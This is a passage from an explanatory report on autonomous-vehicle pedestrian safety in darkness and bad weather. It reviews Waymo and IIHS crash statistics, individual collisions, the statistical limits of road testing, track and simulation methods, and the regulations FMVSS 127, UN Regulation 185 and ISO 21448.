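These results aren't specific to pedestrians. Only about 30 of the 548 crashes involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the study doesn't divide those by light or weather. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), an engineer at the Polytechnic University of Madrid objected that the statistics obscure the specific problems behind the crashes. The wider data set also includes crashes in which a person was driving the automated car. In 72% of the crashes where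 an automated car ran into the back of another vehicle, it was in manual mode.

Differences in reporting can distort comparisons even more. The counts in the supplement work out to about 25 crashes per million miles for automated cars in California in 2022 and about 0.5 for human drivers in 2019. (The supplement gives the human figure as 0.05, which doesn't match its counts.) The human figure covers only crashes that killed or injured someone, while the automated figure also includes minor scrapes, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't show which crash more often.

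### Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo's record is much larger and includes a separate count for pedestrians. Figures Waymo (2026) announced in September cover 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) driven without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, whoever was at fault, which is 93% fewer than the 93 it estimates average human drivers would have had.

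With only seven crashes, chance matters. A standard calculation puts the reduction between about 84% and 97%, if the human estimate is right.

Waymo estimates the human figure from police records in the areas where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, excluding motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. This assumption raises the estimate considerably but doesn't explain the result. Without it, human drivers would have had about 63 pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 89%.

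The published results separate crashes by city, severity and type, but not by rain or darkness, so they don't show how safe the cars are in those conditions. If 5% of Waymo's miles were in rain, those miles would produce about five pedestrian injury crashes at the average human rate. A total of seven could then come from a car that is no safer than a human driver in rain but extremely safe in dry weather, or equally from one that is 93% safer in both.

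Outside researchers have confirmed the general pattern, though for all crashes combined. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026). The study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*, CBT News). There were 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

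The reductions varied by city, with Streetsblog USA (2026) reporting 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may explain the difference. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it counts only injury crashes and covers a longer period. IIHS also said that the federal system for monitoring automated cars needs to improve.

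Other critics question how far the record applies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits what the figures show about other places, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with people driving in the same cities. In the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists. Sataua was reporting that California had just barred Waymo from motorways because its cars kept entering construction zones. Injury statistics don't capture this failure, since the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

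### How do human drivers do at night?

The closest available comparison is by time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published by Waymo, combined crash records with detailed traffic data to estimate how often human drivers crash at different hours. Crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the place and the severity of the crash.

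Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every period of the day studied. For serious injuries, the difference was statistically significant only late at night and in the early morning, when human drivers do worst. Waymo also does more of its driving at those hours and in busy areas than human drivers do. Human drivers following the same pattern would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average, so a benchmark that ignores the time of day makes Waymo's task look easier than it is.

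These results show that Waymo's cars do well at times when it is dark, but not that their sensors are the reason. Human drivers are more likely to be drunk or tired after midnight, so a computer would have an advantage even if it detected people no better than they do. The study also combines all crash types, so it can't show whether the cars keep their advantage when a pedestrian in dark clothes steps off an unlit kerb.

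The California data on rain show only that it was present in about 5% of human-driven crashes. Without knowing how much people drove in the rain, nobody can calculate their crash risk per mile or compare it with a robotaxi's.

### What happened in individual collisions

Because serious collisions between robotaxis and pedestrians are rare, the details of each one can be more useful than the totals. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact.

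The SUV hid the child, so the main problem was occlusion, not weather or darkness. Intent mattered less, because the car couldn't observe the child's behaviour while the child was hidden. If the car was braking at 7 m/s², it needed only about half a metre more to stop, so a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo argued that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. That comparison assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed as the car, so it doesn't settle whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

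In a well-known earlier case, in San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and fled, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her several metres, according to Science Media Centre Spain. She was already on the ground, so the dragging was not caused by a failure to predict whether she would cross.

The fatal Tesla collision described earlier involved poor visibility, but that car was using driver assistance, so the crash doesn't belong in the record of driverless cars. None of the cases in Tempe, Santa Monica and San Francisco involved bad weather leaving a car too little time to judge a pedestrian whose intentions were unclear. There are too few cases to conclude from this that the combination is harmless.

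### Snow, storms and flooded streets

Robotaxi companies have mostly started in places with mild weather, but Waymo is moving into colder cities. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the company's cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. For snow, Waymo has tested in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, as well as on closed tracks and in simulation.

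Its newer cars use heaters and an automated cleaning system to keep the sensors clear. Software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also shares weather data with others in the same city, which could provide the advance fog warnings described above.

By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. Those miles are useful for training, but they are too few to compare its pedestrian safety in snow with that of human drivers. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about one pedestrian injury crash every 2.9 million miles, so a car could be much worse than a human driver in snow and still complete 100,000 miles without injuring a pedestrian.

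Toronto will be a harder test. Experts cited in *Waymo is coming to Toronto* (Hughes, 2026) say that snow can make objects difficult to detect and that adapting to it will take more data and time.

Waymo sets guidelines for when its cars will operate, based on local conditions, and can suspend the service. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company temporarily paused service in San Francisco in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. The problem was flooding rather than pedestrian detection.

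### What suspensions do to the statistics

Suspending an automated car service in dangerous weather is sensible, but it keeps the hardest conditions out of the service's safety record. Human drivers continue to drive in that weather, and their crashes are included in the human benchmark used for comparison.

Avoiding storms probably has a small effect on the average crash rate. Suppose robotaxis and human drivers are equally safe in the same weather, with 0.3 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 1.5 in storms. If 2% of human driving takes place in storms, the human average is 0.324. A robotaxi service that stops for every storm would average 0.3 and appear 7% safer.

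Suspending service in bad weather can't by itself explain Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian crashes. For that to be the whole explanation, more than nine in ten crashes between human drivers and pedestrians would have to happen in weather that keeps robotaxis off the road. In the California data, only about one in twenty human-driven crashes of any kind happened in rain.

The effect on what anyone can learn about storms is much larger. If the cars stop whenever visibility becomes very poor, researchers would learn almost nothing from even a billion more miles about how the cars treat pedestrians in those conditions. The cars may still get caught when the weather turns suddenly, as they did in San Francisco, but those few miles are averaged in with mostly ordinary driving. To compare the cars fairly with human drivers, researchers would need to know when and where each service had stopped,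 so that they could remove the same hours from the human record.

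## How is safety in darkness and bad weather tested?

Dangerous conditions and serious failures are both rare, so even a very large fleet collects data slowly on failures in those conditions. Developers and regulators therefore also rely on test tracks, edited recordings and simulators.

### Why driving alone isn't enough

Suppose a car has driven n kilometres in night rain without a failure, such as hitting a pedestrian. If failures happen independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λn). This chance drops to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

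3/n

To show that a car fails less than once per 10 million km in night rain, a company would need to drive 30 million km in those conditions without a failure. If night rain makes up 3% of its driving, it would have to drive a billion km in total, more than twice the 437 million km in Waymo's record. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each covered 300 km a day would need about nine years. A single failure would raise the total to about 1.6 billion km.

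The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, so strictly, the count should start again with each software update unless engineers can show that the update made nothing worse.

It would take less driving to show only that a car does better in night rain than the average human driver does overall. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers average one pedestrian injury crash every 4.7 million km. To show that it beats that rate, a car would have to drive about 14 million km in night rain without such a crash, or 470 million km in all. But the benchmark is an average over all conditions, and people probably crash at a different rate on rainy nights.

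Distance is also a crude measure because rain keeps people indoors. A car could cover millions of kilometres on wet streets and meet very few pedestrians, and even fewer who hesitate.

### Test tracks and weather chambers

On a test track or in a weather chamber, engineers choose how dark it is, how hard it rains, where a pedestrian dummy stands and when it moves. They can then repeat an encounter that a car on the road might not have for months.

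After 60 test runs without a collision, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free runs. Track tests are therefore good at exposing a car that fails often, but they can't show that a car fails very rarely.

The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three light levels, four pedestrian behaviours and five speeds make 240 combinations. Testing each one 60 times, at ten minutes per run, would take 2,400 hours.

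Artificial rain can be patchy and covers a short stretch of road, as the earlier experiments showed. A bigger limitation is that the pedestrian has to be a dummy, because putting a real person in front of the car would be too dangerous. A dummy can't watch the car and change its mind, so a track test can measure detection and braking well, but not the negotiation over who goes first.

### Adding weather to recordings

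Another method adds simulated fog, rain or snow to sensor data recorded in real traffic. Researchers can then compare the same scene in clear and bad weather, and the data still show how real pedestrians behave, including when they hesitate.

The added weather includes only the effects engineers put into the formula. A formula for fog in the air leaves out drops on the lens and soaked clothing, which mattered a great deal in the British outdoor measurements. Turning day into night is even harder, because software must darken the image, add sensor noise and work out what the headlights would have lit.

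When software adds rain to a recording made on a dry afternoon, the people in it don't respond to the new weather by starting to hurry or pulling up their hoods.

The tested software also cannot change what happens next in a recording. If the original car drove at a steady 50 km/h and the tested software would have slowed to 30 km/h at 1.5 m/s², the tested car would be about 10 metres behind the recorded viewpoint after 3.7 seconds. Its sensors would have captured the pedestrian from a different distance, and the pedestrian might have responded to the braking. Some newer tools can redraw the scene from the new position, but the pedestrian's reaction is still a guess.

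### Full simulation

A full simulator creates the street, the weather, the sensor data and the other road users. Engineers can use it to run closed-loop tests and to repeat the same encounter in sunshine and in night rain without endangering anyone.

The hard part of simulation is making the sensor data realistic. Piazzoni and colleagues explain that the data's quality depends on models of the sensor and the surroundings, both of which take a lot of computing. A simulated camera has to produce images at the same resolution and rate as the real one. They also cite work in which detection software transferred poorly between simulated and real images, so a detector's success in simulated rain is weak evidence of how it will perform in real rain.

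Their perception error model, described earlier, avoids this problem because it doesn't need simulated images. They cite a study of emergency braking to support this approach. According to that study, simulated images don't need to look real if the errors that reach the planner have the same distribution as real errors.

Engineers would still have to measure the detector's errors in real night rain, but they would need much less data than for counting crashes. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians, 400 independent encounters are enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Engineers can then use the simulator to explore what happens when a miss coincides with a dangerous crossing. The results will be wrong if misses and dangerous crossings are linked in ways that the model leaves out.

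### The simulated pedestrian matters too

Simulated people can distort the results as much as simulated sensors can. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) compared the standard "AI walker" in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, with a new pedestrian model that has some human limitations.

The new simulated pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and misjudges their distance. It can stop, walk, run or step back. It reconsiders this choice every 0.3 seconds and takes another 0.35 seconds, on average, to change its movement. Wang and colleagues trained it by trial and error, giving it 40 points for reaching the other side and deducting 120 for being hit and smaller amounts for delay, running and near misses.

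The pedestrian learned to hesitate without being programmed to, and hesitated more in dense traffic. It also accepted shorter gaps after a long wait and sometimes started to cross and then retreated. Studies of real people have found the same tendencies, although the exact timings differ.

In simulation, cars hit the standard pedestrian in 23.3% of 2,000 runs and the more human-like one in 7.5% of 10,000. Both sets of runs used CARLA's ordinary background traffic, so changing only the pedestrian cut the collision rate by about two-thirds. How often an automated car hits people in simulation therefore depends partly on how the simulated people behave.

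A crude test pedestrian can make a car look more dangerous than it is by walking into traffic that a real person would avoid. It can also hide problems. Wang and colleagues point out that scripted pedestrians may never test how the car responds to someone who starts to cross and then stops. An agile pedestrian can hide a car's faults too, by jumping clear when the car should have braked. Testers therefore need to count how often the pedestrian had to run or step back, as well as collisions.

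Comparing two planners using the same simulated pedestrian is more reliable than relying on either planner's collision rate alone. The ranking could still change with a different simulated pedestrian, since a planner that handles steady walkers well may struggle with people who turn back.

Neither of the CARLA pedestrians is realistic enough to give a real-world collision rate. If 7.5% of real crossings ended in a collision, someone who crossed two streets a day would be hit about once a week. The simulated rate is this high partly because Wang and colleagues had switched off the vehicles' yielding to pedestrians.

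The points system may be another reason. Crossing earns 40 points plus 5 for progress, and a collision deducts 120. If we ignore the smaller penalties, a pedestrian with one last chance to cross gains points on average by going whenever the risk of being hit is below 45/165, or 27%. Few real people would accept that risk. A larger collision penalty might make pedestrians more careful, but it might also leave more of them stuck at the kerb, which happened in 10.2% of runs.

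Wang and colleagues kept the weather and light fixed during training and did not include an automated driving system in their study. Their result is therefore a reason to interpret simulations cautiously, but it does not measure how safe automated cars are in the dark.

### The US test for braking in the dark

The most detailed official test of pedestrian detection in darkness is in a US rule for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. The rule covers new cars and light trucks, most of which have a human driver. To pass, a car must warn the driver and then stop or slow by itself without touching a pedestrian dummy. The full text is in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

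| Dummy | Car's speed | Daylight | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the right to the middle of the car's path | 10–60 km/h | Yes | Yes |
| Adult walking from the right to the edge of the car's path | 10–60 km/h | Yes | No |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Yes | No |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Yes | No |
| Adult standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Yes | Yes |
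| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Yes | Yes |

"Darkness" means no more than 0.2 lux, which is about the light of a full moon and much darker than a lit street. Testers run the dark tests once with dipped headlights and once with full beams.

The conditions are otherwise good. The road is dry and has plenty of grip, the sensors are clean, and testers stop for rain, snow, fog or smoke and avoid driving towards a low sun. The rule therefore does not cover sun glare, fog or airborne dust, the conditions examined in the federal investigation of Tesla.

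The car doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions either, because the crossing dummies walk at a constant speed and never stop or turn back. At 60 km/h, with the half-second delay and dry-road braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 28 metres to stop, so it must react 1.7 seconds before impact. The dummy takes about 2.9 seconds to walk the 4 metres to the middle of the car's path, so it has been walking for 1.2 seconds by then. On a wet road, the car would have only about half a second to watch it walk, even with perfect sensors.

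The rule also requires tests for unnecessary braking. The car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles at 80 km/h without braking hard. Both tests take place in daylight, so they can't show whether the car brakes for spray or for reflections at night.

One requirement is that the system continuously check for malfunctions, including any loss of performance caused solely by something blocking a sensor, and alert the driver. The wording covers mud on a camera but doesn't mention fog in front of a clean one.

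Manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers have an extra year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, as described in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the change is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register. The proposal would also add procedures to check that a car can detect a malfunction and warn the driver.

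NHTSA's reason is that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

When the agency adopted the rule in 2024, it estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially confusing because the government is also trying to speed up the arrival of automated cars, which use automatic braking too, according to a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

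The test results support arguments both for and against enforcing the rule early. If many cars can't yet pass, early enforcement could push manufacturers to make braking more sensitive and cause false alarms. But poor performance in low light is also the problem the rule is meant to fix.

### Safety ratings

Rating programmes can test cars before the law requires it. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the institute introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added night-time testing. The *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) from Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, includes a low-light procedure in an annex.

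The US government's rating programme has moved more slowly. The government planned to add pedestrian braking to its ratings for 2026 models but postponed this to 2027 models after carmakers objected (Shepardson, 2025). Carmakers said the government hadn't published the procedures for a related test of how well cars protect pedestrians in a crash.

Nearly every new car in the United States now has automatic emergency braking, but that is little evidence of how well it works at night. Under a voluntary pledge by 20 carmakers, a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 16 km/h in either of two tests, one at 19 km/h and one at 40 km/h, or by 8 km/h in both. The tests used another vehicle as the target, not a pedestrian. According to IIHS, many current systems do much better and can typically detect pedestrians.

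### Rules for automated driving systems

Unlike FMVSS 127, the new United Nations rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough to sell. As Sidley explains, the rules don't set a single pass mark.

The UN forum adopted two parallel texts in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles from cars to buses and lorries, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other text, a global technical regulation, requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

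Manufacturers must also show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, UN News reports. This addresses the problem with the CARLA pedestrians if assessors examine the simulated people as closely as the simulated sensors. After a vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report its performance, and the vehicle must record safety data.

Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, describes it as adopted, with countries still able to opt out. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, told AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

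A safety case can cover rain, darkness and a hesitant pedestrian together, which a short list of track tests can't. But it depends on the manufacturer thinking of the right combinations and on assessors noticing any that are missing. FMVSS 127 covers far fewer situations, but anyone with a track and the right dummies can repeat its tests and compare cars.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, offers a way to look for combinations of conditions that tests have missed. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera can't pick out a dark coat against a dark wall. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They then redesign the system or restrict where it operates to reduce the known hazards, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and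 driving.

The standard doesn't specify how many kilometres are enough or what failure rate is acceptable in night rain. Manufacturers have to set and justify those targets themselves, and the 3/n rule applies again here.

### Which combinations remain untested?

The table compares FMVSS 127 with four of the experiments described so far.

| Test | Darkness | Rain or fog | Hesitating pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
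| FMVSS 127 | Yes | No | No |
| Dummy on the Virginia test track | Yes | Rain | No |
| Dummy in the German weather hall | No | Both | No |
| Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian | No | No | Yes |
| Simulated cases for the Waterloo campus shuttle | No | No | Yes |

None of these tests combines rain at night with a pedestrian who hesitates. The Virginia tests come closest to reproducing the poor visibility, and the Waterloo simulations to reproducing the pedestrian's behaviour.

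FMVSS 127 also leaves out several simpler combinations. A car can pass without being tested with a child who emerges from behind parked cars in the dark, an adult who hurries across from the left at night, or any pedestrian on a wet road. Companies may test these cases privately, and the UN rules could lead them to show regulators the results, but the results would not necessarily become public.
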